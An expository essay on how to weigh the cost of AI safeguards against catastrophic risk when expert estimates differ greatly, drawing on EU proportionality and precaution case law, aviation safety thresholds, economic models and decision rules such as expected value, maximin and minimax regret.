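# Calibrating AI safety effort to risk when the size of the risk is unknown

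## What proportionality requires and why an unknown risk upsets it

Proportionality is the principle that a protective measure should match the risk it reduces. In AI safety, it applies to what the developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots and software agents, should do before and after releasing it. The developer can filter out dangerous requests, limit who gets access, monitor use, protect the model's files against theft, or withhold the model. Each of these measures takes money, causes delay or prevents the model from doing some useful work.

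Few people object to matching safety effort to risk. But for the gravest harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, informed estimates of the probability can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Depending on the estimate, a safeguard can seem excessive, or leaving it out can seem negligent.

### The legal test

European Union law has a well-developed principle of proportionality. It binds EU regulators, including those who enforce the AI Act. The Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of the proportionality test and applies them to the testing of AI models. A measure is suitable if it has at least some minimum effect in serving a legitimate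 aim. It is necessary if no less burdensome measure would work equally well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

An engineer can assess a safeguard's suitability and necessity while knowing little about the size of the risk. For example, tests can show that a filter blocks most requests for weapon designs, and that a less burdensome filter blocks fewer, even if no one knows how many people would have gone on to build the weapon. Balancing requires an estimate of the risk, because the benefit of a safeguard is the harm it averts, which depends on how much harm would have occurred without it. Mougan and colleagues therefore tie the balancing step to the latest estimate of the probability and severity of harm, and to how much confidence that estimate deserves. If the estimate spans a factor of ten thousand, so does the estimated benefit, which then may or may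 not outweigh the burden.

Courts have faced this difficulty before and have mostly avoided it. A standard statement of the proportionality test comes from the European Court of Justice's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), a case about hormones given to farm animals. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, had banned five of these hormones. Several companies and Fedesa, a European animal-health federation, objected that scientific evidence showed the hormones were safe. They also argued that a ban would create a black market, that informing consumers would be enough, and that the losses to traders were out of proportion to any public benefit.

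The Court rejected all of it. It declined to examine the evidence on safety because national authorities disagreed about the danger, and that disagreement was enough to leave the choice with the Council. It addressed balancing in one sentence, holding that the aims were important enough to justify "even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders", and did not require anyone to estimate how many people the hormones might harm.

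A court can reason like this because it does not choose the measure. Here it asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate". According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), judges usually apply this kind of lenient standard to acts of the EU itself and a stricter one to national measures, under which the state must have chosen the least restrictive means. So the hormone judgment defines how much discretion a regulator has but gives little help in using it. The importance of the aim does not help someone choose between a safeguard that costs $1 million and one that costs $100 million, because the aim is equally important in both cases.

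### Acting before anyone has established the risk

Alongside proportionality, the precautionary principle allows authorities to take protective action before science has established a serious risk. Its best-known wording is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment, but it now applies well beyond that. After reviewing the Court's case law, Ferri (2025) argues that the principle could be key to acting in the early phases of an emergency, when people believe that a serious risk exists but cannot be sure.

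The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) reconciles precaution and proportionality, which seem to conflict because one favors haste and the other restraint, by separating two decisions. The first is whether to act at all under uncertainty, which is a political decision because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. Before making it, officials must identify a possible harm and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can, and that evaluation must leave the risk uncertain. The second decision is how to act. It is subject to the ordinary rules of risk management, with proportionality listed first, so a regulator may act early but must still keep its measures proportionate.

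Several of the European Commission's more particular instructions fit the AI case rather well, though their drafters had food and chemicals in mind:

- Officials should take account of a minority scientific view, provided that its holders are credible.
- Measures should not aim at zero risk. A total ban will sometimes be excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
- Officials must compare the consequences of acting with those of not acting, in the long and the short term, and may give weight to things that an economic analysis leaves out.
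- A measure is provisional. It lasts as long as the science stays inconclusive and the risk seems too high, and research must continue in the meantime.

The Commission wants measures to be proportional to the "chosen level of protection" rather than to the risk. This helps, since a society can decide how safe it wants to be without knowing how safe it is. But to tell whether a given safeguard reaches the chosen level, one still has to know roughly how much risk there is to remove. Where data are poor, the Commission suggests that assessors could assume the worst at each step. It acknowledges that these assumptions add up and exaggerate the real risk, but says they give some assurance against underestimating it.

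Two later disputes over pesticides show how judges have handled this. In 2010 the European Court of Justice considered a case about fenarimol, which the company Gowan wanted to sell. The United Kingdom had assessed the substance for the EU and found no unacceptable risk, and an expert working group agreed. The Commission still approved it for only 18 months, and only for the uses already assessed, because it was concerned that fenarimol might disrupt hormones. Gowan argued that this amounted to a ban and to a demand for proof that the substance posed no risk at all.

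The Court sided with the Commission. It held that the concern was not "purely hypothetical" because some member states had put forward evidence, studies existed on substances of this kind, and international work on how to test for the effect was unfinished. It found the decision proportionate because the approval was renewable, other uses could follow once someone had assessed them, and the Commission had wide discretion. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* argues that the Court never checked whether the Commission had done its analysis properly. That seems a little harsh on the first half of the judgment, where the Court did consider whether there was evidence for the concern, but it is fair on the second half, where the Court noted that the Commission had tried to strike a balance and didn't examine the matter further.

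Regulators' discretion has limits, however. *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), from the General Court of the European Union, reports two judgments on insecticides that may harm bees. The court upheld the restrictions on three neonicotinoids but annulled most of those on a fourth insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not first assessed the consequences of acting and of not acting. The court held that this omission itself breached the precautionary principle. A regulator who invokes precaution must therefore compare those consequences, even if nobody can demand that the comparison include a precise number.

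A rule that excludes cost sets no point at which risk reduction should stop, so people choose one out of sight. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines the Act's first draft, which came close to such a rule by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from the rules on medical devices, where the Commission had read it as excluding economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to go on weighing costs and to keep the calculation in a separate document. Medical devices have a much narrower purpose than a general AI model, which if anything makes the example stronger.

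### Known, uncertain and deeply uncertain

"Unknown risk" can refer to several situations, and what helps in one may be useless in another. If an urn holds a hundred balls and fifty are known to be red, the probability of drawing red is one half, and further study can't improve that estimate. If the urn holds red and black balls in a mix nobody has counted, the probability is uncertain, but everyone agrees that the uncertainty is about the mix and that drawing some balls would narrow the range of plausible mixes.

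Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would produce them. For example, observers of draws from an urn might dispute whether it holds only balls, whether someone refills it between draws, and whether earlier draws from other urns count as evidence. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel say that probability cannot treat disputes among experts over the probabilities or doubt about the structure of the model.

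Only some of the uncertainty about risk from AI models is ordinary. More trials will narrow the estimate of how often a filter lets a forbidden request through. The yearly probability that a released model contributes to a catastrophe is harder to estimate because it depends on how many people would try to cause one, what stops them now, how much the model adds to what they could do anyway, and how others would respond. Experts whose estimates differ a thousandfold usually disagree about several of these factors at once, so more data on the filter will not resolve their disagreement.

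### Why aviation can set a number

Aircraft safety is the usual example of proportionality applied with numbers. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, grades failures by their consequences and sets a maximum frequency for each grade. A "major" failure, which might distress passengers or overload the crew, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is one in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, and about one in a billion for a "catastrophic" failure, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the airplane.

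The billion has a history. In the 1960s British regulators were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a ceiling of one in 10 million for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared ceiling proved impractical. So they assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

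10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Nobody can confirm such a figure by flying, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, which they do know. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a component has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of failing during an average flight, and there is a 4 in 1,000 chance that a hidden fault is already present elsewhere. Assuming the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a billion.

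That design still fails, because the FAA separately limits how likely a hidden fault may be. The agency is generally cautious about relying on its numerical threshold. It doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, whatever the calculated probability, and it doesn't accept a low calculated probability if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It exempts certain cabin safety equipment from probability analysis, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the odds, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, developers may rely on disciplined design and checking, with a rigor that depends on how bad a malfunction would be. These exceptions are arguably a better precedent for AI than the one-in-a-billion threshold.

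For a general-purpose model, the inputs to each step of the Concorde calculation are missing. There is no record of AI catastrophes to provide a base rate, so there is no share of that rate to assign to any cause. No one can list all the ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, because users keep finding new uses for it and some are looking for harmful ones. Experts convened by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, at the 2025 AI Action Summit raised much the same objections. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also records the reply that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss limits on its risk.

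The rejoinder is right that an industry can start discussing acceptable risk before it has a long accident record. It is less helpful on the problem of open-ended use, because a reactor has a single purpose and its designers can at least try to list the ways it might fail. A regulator could adopt a numerical limit for AI tomorrow but would have no way to find out whether a given model meets it.

### Four ways to decide, and an example

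People who must choose safeguards without knowing the size of the risk have four broad approaches. First, they can estimate expected harm by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and summing the results, then pay for a safeguard when it removes more harm than it costs. Second, they can set aside the probability and choose measures that do tolerably well at every level of risk that informed people consider plausible. Third, they can do as many AI companies do and set a capability threshold in advance, which is an ability that would make a model dangerous, and strengthen safeguards once a model reaches it. Fourth, a developer can spend the money on testing first and decide on safeguards when the risk estimate is good enough.

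Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a new AI model, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, counting all its harm in money. Three groups of experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe over the coming year if the developer releases the model in the standard way. One group puts it at 1 in 100,000, another at 1 in 1,000 and the third at 1 in 10. The developer can release the model in the standard way at no extra cost, add strong safeguards for $50 million, which would cut the probability by 90%, or withhold the model, which would cost $800 million and remove the risk.

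The cost of each option is what the developer pays plus the expected harm that remains. If safeguards reduce the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, for instance, the remaining expected harm is $10 million. Adding the $50 million the developer pays for safeguards brings the total to $60 million.

| Total cost, in millions of dollars | Probability 1 in 100,000 | Probability 1 in 1,000 | Probability 1 in 10 |
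|---|---|---|---|
| Standard release | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Strong safeguards | 50.1 | 60 | 1,050 |
| Withholding | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Each group would pick a different row, because standard release is the best option on the lowest estimate, safeguards on the middle one and withholding on the highest. To merge the three columns into one, somebody would have to say how likely each group is to be right, and under deep uncertainty the parties do not agree on that either.

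If a regulator ordered these safeguards, they would pass the legal test of suitability, because they cut the risk by nine-tenths whichever group is right. They would also be necessary if nothing cheaper worked as well. But they cost $50 million, and the harm they avert is worth $0.9 million on the lowest estimate, $90 million on the middle one and $9 billion on the highest. The order is plainly excessive on the lowest estimate and easy to defend on the other two, and the balancing step has no rule for choosing which estimate to use.

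## Weighing the cost of safeguards against expected harm

People who believe in expected value would average the estimates from the three groups of experts, weighting each by how likely it is to be right, and then choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. Defenders of this approach reply that the developer will act on some probability whether or not anyone writes it down. Releasing the model in the standard way to save $50 million makes sense only if a catastrophe is quite unlikely. Stating a figure lets other people check and dispute that assumption, while a developer who calls the risk unknowable and releases anyway relies on it without giving critics a figure to check.

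Expected value also shows when to stop spending on safety, which the "as far as possible" rule in the AI Act's first draft did not. Spending should rise until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. At the middle estimate of 1 in 1,000, the safeguards are worth their price, but withholding the model would cost another $750 million to prevent the remaining $10 million of expected harm. The developer should therefore install the safeguards and release the model, even though withholding it is safer.

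### The break-even probability

A safeguard pays for itself when the probability of the harm, times the loss, times the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, exceeds its cost. Rearranging gives the probability at which it only just does so:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of risk removed)

The strong safeguards break even when the probability of harm without them is $50 million ÷ ($100 billion × 0.9), or about 1 in 1,800. Withholding costs another $750 million and removes the last tenth of the risk, so it breaks even with the safeguards at a probability of $750 million ÷ ($100 billion × 0.1), or 7.5%.

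So standard release is best if the probability is below 1 in 1,800, withholding is best if it is above 7.5%, and safeguards are best anywhere in between. The upper limit of that middle range is 135 times the lower limit. To choose well, the developer only needs to know which range the probability falls in, and people who can't agree on a number might still agree that it is above 1 in 1,800.

This weakens the claim that every choice implies a probability. A choice implies a range of probabilities, and sometimes not even that, since a developer may add safeguards to please a regulator or avoid bad press. But people can still argue about the range. Anyone who opposes the safeguards because of their cost has to believe that the risk is below 1 in 1,800, the loss is smaller than $100 billion, or the safeguards work less well than claimed.

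Courts do something similar in negligence cases. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, common law judges consider how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what precautions would have cost, and how much precautions would have reduced the activity's usefulness. Judges rarely calculate the balance, because they can't put precise figures on the outcomes. They mostly try to avoid requiring precautions that are clearly excessive or clearly inadequate for the risk, and a break-even probability is fairly well suited to that purpose.

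### Averaging estimates that differ ten-thousandfold

With equal weight on the three estimates, the mean probability is 3.4%. Standard release then has an expected cost of $3,367 million, compared with $800 million for withholding and $387 million for safeguards, so safeguards are the least expensive option by a wide margin.

About 99% of that mean comes from the highest estimate. If the other two groups each raised their estimate tenfold, the mean would rise only from 3.4% to 3.7%. Averaging the estimates therefore mainly means deciding how much weight the most pessimistic group deserves.

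The weight given to each group's estimate matters little here. Safeguards are the best choice if the group with the highest estimate gets anywhere from about 0.05% to 75% of the weight and the other two groups split the rest equally. If the rest all goes to the most optimistic group, the lower limit rises to a little over 0.5% and the upper limit hardly changes. Someone who gives the pessimists a 1 in 100 chance of being right would therefore make the same choice as someone who thinks they are probably right. The method of averaging doesn't change the choice either. The geometric mean of the three estimates, which treats a tenfold error the same in both directions, is 1 in 1,000. Safeguards are still the best choice at that risk, though it is 34 times lower than the ordinary mean.

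Expected value is most useful in cases like this, where people can disagree a thousandfold about the probability and still reach the same decision. But the example holds the other inputs fixed, and people dispute those too for real models.

The comparison also depends on the size of the loss. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so a loss of $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. At that loss, the safeguards break even at a probability of 1 in 180,000, so even the most optimistic group should want them. Withholding is better than safeguards when the probability is above 0.075%, and giving the highest estimate a weight of about 0.25% is enough to reach that level.

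The other is how well the safeguards work. At the mean probability of 3.4%, they must remove at least 78% of the risk to cost less than withholding. If they remove only half, their total cost is about $1.7 billion, more than twice that of withholding. Testing alone cannot establish how much of the risk a filter removes, because that also depends on attacks nobody has tried yet.

### How much a society should spend

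*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy and to the risk of human extinction. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year of GDP per person. If the risk lies ten or twenty years ahead, eliminating it would justify spending 5–10% of income every year until then.

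Spending will not remove all of it, so the March 2025 draft of the paper adds a model of how well spending works. In the baseline case:

- The risk of extinction is 1%, and it strikes once, after ten years.
- Half of that risk can't be removed at any price.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Jones finds it optimal to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers optimal spending to 8.3% of GDP, and also counting one future generation of the same size as the present one raises it to 29.5%. Jones then drew the main inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was low and spending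 did little to reduce it.

However, the baseline figure seems inconsistent with its own inputs. If half of a 1% risk is removable and spending a year's GDP removes half of that, the chance of extinction falls by a quarter of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $25,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which achieve more than later ones, return only about 40 cents each. The inconsistency probably comes from mismatched units, because the draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending against ten years' income. With consistent units, the optimal spending in the model would be zero at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk.

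Those higher risks have some support in a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The case for heavy spending therefore holds for anyone who accepts such answers, but it is much weaker for someone who puts the risk at 1% and also accepts Jones's guess about how little the spending would reduce it. That guess matters at least as much as the probability. The safeguards in the example remove 90% of a risk for $50 million, which is far better value than spending a year's GDP to halve part of one. The developer should adopt safeguards like these first where they exist.

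Shulman and Thornley also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on reducing catastrophic risk than governments now do. They deliberately avoid relying on the interests of people in the far future. They say an argument based on those interests would require governments to reduce extinction risk even if that demanded extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and that a democratic government could not use such an argument to guide policy.

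### When waiting is worth its cost

A developer can release a model to a few users, watch what happens and widen access later, instead of making the single choice assumed so far. Expected value can favor this caution even if the developer is risk-neutral, because some harms cannot be undone.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled an economy that can replace an old technology with a faster-growing one, sector by sector. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which case some sectors cannot switch back to the old one. As years pass without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming and lets more sectors adopt the new technology.

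In their illustration, the planner starts with a 20% probability of disaster and expects any disaster to take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors that adopt can't reverse the decision. By their formula, the probability of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

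Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that brings faster growth should be adopted more slowly if its potential damages are large. They assume that damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

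Acemoglu and Lensman show that private firms in their model would adopt the technology faster than the planner would, because the firms bear only part of the damage it causes. They also show that a regulator can improve on that outcome by temporarily barring the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm.

All this assumes that people learn about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that they learn only by using the technology, and that wider use reveals harm sooner. Suppose that one period of full use brings a benefit of 1, that the damage is 10 if the technology turns out to be harmful, and that the planner values the next period at 90% of the present one. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm, p, is below 10%. With learning,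 full use in the first period reveals the truth, and the planner can stop if the news is bad. The expected payoff is

(1 − 10p) + 0.9 × (1 − p)

and this stays positive until p reaches about 17%. The planner should accept an expected loss now for the sake of what it teaches.

If adoption is irreversible but the numbers are the same, full adoption is best only when p is below about 5.5%. At 10%, the planner should adopt halfway, which gives an even chance of discovering the harm while limiting the damage it cannot then undo.

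Which model fits AI depends on the harm. Gans considers harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which appear gradually and leave time to respond. Learning by doing is poorly suited to finding out whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons. How a system is released also matters, because a developer can switch off a system on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

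Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator caps how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this speed limit gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately learns, and even if the firm gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. The result is impressive, but the regulator still sets the cap using a probability that the technology is harmful. The guarantee therefore covers ignorance about the firm and does not resolve disagreement over the risk itself.

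That disagreement also undermines a standard remedy, a tax equal to the harm a product is expected to cause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider developers who are more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society. A developer's response to the tax depends on its own beliefs, which the regulator can't see, so the regulator can't find the right rate. In their model, the regulator does better by deciding whether a developer may release a product at once or must first try it on a limited group of users. After a trial, the regulator allows wider release or has the product withdrawn. Deciding what is safe enough still depends on society's estimate of the risk, and the model assumes that society has one.

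Waiting is also worth more if researchers use the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI development by no more than a year, without knowing how productive safety research will be. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI if development goes at full speed. By the end of the schedule, the risk without safety research would be 57 times the cap. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times, which would take at least 17.2 months even if AI companies devoted all their computing power to safety. The schedule allows 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

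One of Gan's policies keeps both promises at productivity somewhat above that minimum. The companies work on safety first, then follow their original development path using the extra computing power they gained in the meantime. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

Gan leaves it to others to weigh those two figures, which they can do with the break-even formula. Giving up 13% of the services to remove 67 percentage points of risk is worthwhile if the harm from the catastrophe would exceed about a fifth of the services' value, as the harm from a permanent loss of human control surely would. For someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, the same sacrifice could remove at most a tenth of a percentage point, so it would be worthwhile only if the harm were at least 130 times the services' value.

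### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Expected harm is a sum over possible outcomes, and the least likely ones can make up most of it. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that the sum can even be infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem.

The argument starts from the premise that people have little or no experience of extremes, so their estimates have a "fat tail", in which the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. Using 22 climate studies and some allowance for further feedbacks, Weitzman estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, though he called the numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

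Economists also usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and that its value grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. In a fat tail, that value can rise faster than the probability falls as outcomes get worse. The expected value of a dollar set aside for the future is then infinite, and people today should give up almost everything to provide it.

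Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, worked out a simplified version that shows what the theorem needs. Let *c* be consumption, and suppose that near zero its probability density is proportional to *c*^*k*, so that a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Let *α*, which is greater than 1, measure how strongly people dislike risk, so that their utility near zero is proportional to −*c*^(1−*α*). Multiplying the two gives terms that vary as *c*^(*k*+1−*α*), and their sum down to zero is finite only if

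*k* + 2 − *α* > 0

With *k* = 1.5 and *α* = 2.5, the left side is 1 and expected utility is finite, but with *k* = 1 and *α* = 3.5, the left side is −0.5 and expected utility is minus infinity. A fat tail therefore has this effect only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

Nordhaus objects mainly to the assumption that the loss is unlimited. If deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's assumptions imply that people should pay even if the probability of impact were 1 in 10²⁰, and no society behaves like that. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, likewise finds that fat tails would justify giving up close to 100% of GDP, and argues that this conclusion no longer follows once the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit.

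Weitzman had accepted that some such limit is necessary, and proposed something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilization as a whole. But the limit is "presumably very big", and the answer then depends on its size. In a later reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

Putting a finite limit on the loss doesn't settle the developer's choice. If the catastrophe is human extinction and each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion. The safeguards in the example would then break even at a probability of about 1 in 1.4 billion, and withholding the model would be better than using them above roughly 1 in 11 million. Nobody can say whether a given model's risk is above or below these thresholds.

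Another reply is to discount probabilities that have little evidence behind them. The crudest way is to treat every probability below some cutoff as zero. Any cutoff is arbitrary, and it fails when small risks accumulate. A developer who ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 could release a thousand models, each with a risk just under the cutoff, and run a total risk of almost 1%.

A more defensible approach is to treat a speculative estimate as weak evidence and move it toward what one believed beforehand. This stops people from winning an argument just by naming a larger catastrophe. But when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, their prior beliefs usually account for much of the difference, so the optimist and the pessimist will each discount the other's estimate. A consistent analyst would also be as skeptical of speculative benefits, such as the chance that a withheld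 model would have helped stop a pandemic.

Nordhaus adds that a terrible outcome should influence a decision only if the decision can change the outcome's probability or size. If nobody can deflect the largest asteroids, for example, they should not affect how much is spent on deflection. An AI developer should likewise count only the part of an extinction risk that its safeguards would remove.

These problems don't rule out using expected value in the original example, where the loss is $100 billion and the pessimists' estimate of 1 in 10 is not tiny. With losses a thousand or a million times larger, the choice depends on very small weights that nobody can justify. This is the main appeal of rules that use no weights, such as guarding against the worst case or limiting regret.

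## Choosing measures that hold up whatever the risk turns out to be

If nobody can justify the weights, a developer can do without them by looking for an option that turns out tolerably well whichever group of experts is right.

The case for measures that hold up at any level of risk is strongest when the probability estimate rests only on personal judgment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor say that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, such as car insurers have, or a precise model, such as poker players have. They find neither for AI catastrophes.

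Giving every estimate equal weight doesn't help. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) argues in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that equal weights are as arbitrary as any others. In the example, the pessimists get a third of the weight only because there are three groups. If the optimists split into two camps over some detail, the pessimists' share would drop to a quarter without anyone having learned anything new.

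A government that restricts people's freedom also has to justify this to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a risk estimate many reasonable people reject is enough. They prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. People who will never agree on the probability might still support such a policy.

Sometimes one option beats another on every estimate of the risk, so the choice between them doesn't depend on which estimate is right. Gilboa, Schmeidler and their co-authors call that preference "objectively rational" in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*. Strong safeguards would beat standard release on all three estimates if the catastrophe cost $10 trillion. But at $100 billion, no option beats another on all three, so the developer needs a rule for choosing.

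### Guarding against the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Across the three estimates, standard release costs up to $10 billion, strong safeguards up to $1.05 billion, and withholding the model $800 million. A developer who follows maximin therefore withholds the model.

In effect, this developer treats the pessimists as right. If the pessimists lowered their estimate from 10% to below 7.5%, the developer would switch to safeguards. The other two groups could change their estimates without affecting the choice, as long as they stayed below the pessimists' estimate.

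Each of these figures averages over the chance that no catastrophe happens, so it is not strictly a worst outcome. The worst outcome of a standard release is a $100 billion catastrophe. With safeguards, it is the same catastrophe plus the $50 million already spent. Maximin would rank safeguards below standard release if it were applied to these outcomes, and it would require withholding the model even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, which hardly anyone would defend.

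The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed the less strict version, which compares options by their worst average outcomes. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The first has 50 of each, and the mix in the second is unknown. People who can win $100 by betting on a color tend to prefer the first urn, whichever color they bet on. No single probability explains this, because anyone who thinks red is less than 50% likely in the second urn must think black is more than 50% likely there, and should prefer that urn when betting on black.

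Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have a set of probabilities in mind for the second urn and judge each bet by the lowest expected value that the set allows. If the share of red balls could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a bet on either color is worth only $30 at worst, compared with $50 for a bet on the first urn. In general, if *C* is the set of probability distributions a person takes seriously,

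value of an option = the lowest expected utility it has under any distribution in *C*

They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they were using this formula. Most of the conditions are standard, but two are distinctive. First, blending each of two options with the same sure thing must not reverse a person's preference between them. Second, someone who is indifferent between two options must like a blend of them at least as much as either, because blending can hedge. For instance, combining half a bet on red with half a bet on black in the second urn pays $50 for certain.

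The set of probabilities in the theorem comes from the choices a person already makes, so the theorem does not determine which probabilities belong in it. A developer who dismisses the pessimists would install safeguards, while one who takes them seriously would withhold the model, and both can meet every condition of the theorem.

### Limiting regret

Maximin doesn't account for the resources a precaution wastes if the danger turns out to be small. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested, does. An option's regret in a given scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that scenario, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest.

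| Regret, in millions of dollars | Probability 1 in 100,000 | Probability 1 in 1,000 | Probability 1 in 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard release | 0 | 40 | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Strong safeguards | 49.1 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Withholding | 799 | 740 | 0 | 799 |

Like expected value, this rule favors safeguards, but it doesn't use any weights. Compared with safeguards, withholding the model saves $250 million if the pessimists are right and loses at least $740 million if either of the other groups is right.

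The choice still depends on the extreme estimates. If the pessimists raised their estimate above about 15.5%, the regret from safeguards would exceed $799 million and the rule would select withholding.

Oddly, an offer the developer would turn down can also change which of the other options the rule favors. Suppose a government offers to take over the model on terms that would cost the developer $3 billion at the two lower estimates but only $100 million at the highest. The developer should refuse, because the largest regret from accepting is almost $3 billion. But the offer lowers the best possible cost at the highest estimate to $100 million, which raises the regret from safeguards there to $950 million. The maximum regret from withholding is still $799 million, so the rule now favors withholding over safeguards. This is a good reason to use regret to compare options but not to make the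 final decision.

### Which scenarios count

So far, withholding the model has cost the same in every scenario. Now suppose that banks and hospitals would have used the model to find and fix flaws in their software, and that attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe from releasing the model is 1 in 1,000. Standard release still costs $100 million and safeguards still cost $60 million, but withholding costs $5 billion because defenders lack the model.

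Maximin now favors safeguards, since their worst cost of $1,050 million is far below $5 billion. Adding the new scenario to the list was enough to change the choice, even though nobody revised an estimate of catastrophe or said how likely the scenario is. The choice under minimax regret stays the same, because the addition only raises the largest regret from withholding, to $4,940 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting access to AI models can backfire. If only a few companies have capable models, many products depend on each model, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it in every product that uses it. The restrictions also offer little protection once someone steals a model or another country learns to build one.

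The choice of scenarios therefore has much of the influence that the weights had. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a version of maximin, would include only credible threats. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability. That is true, but deciding whether to include a scenario takes a much rougher judgment than deciding whether its probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

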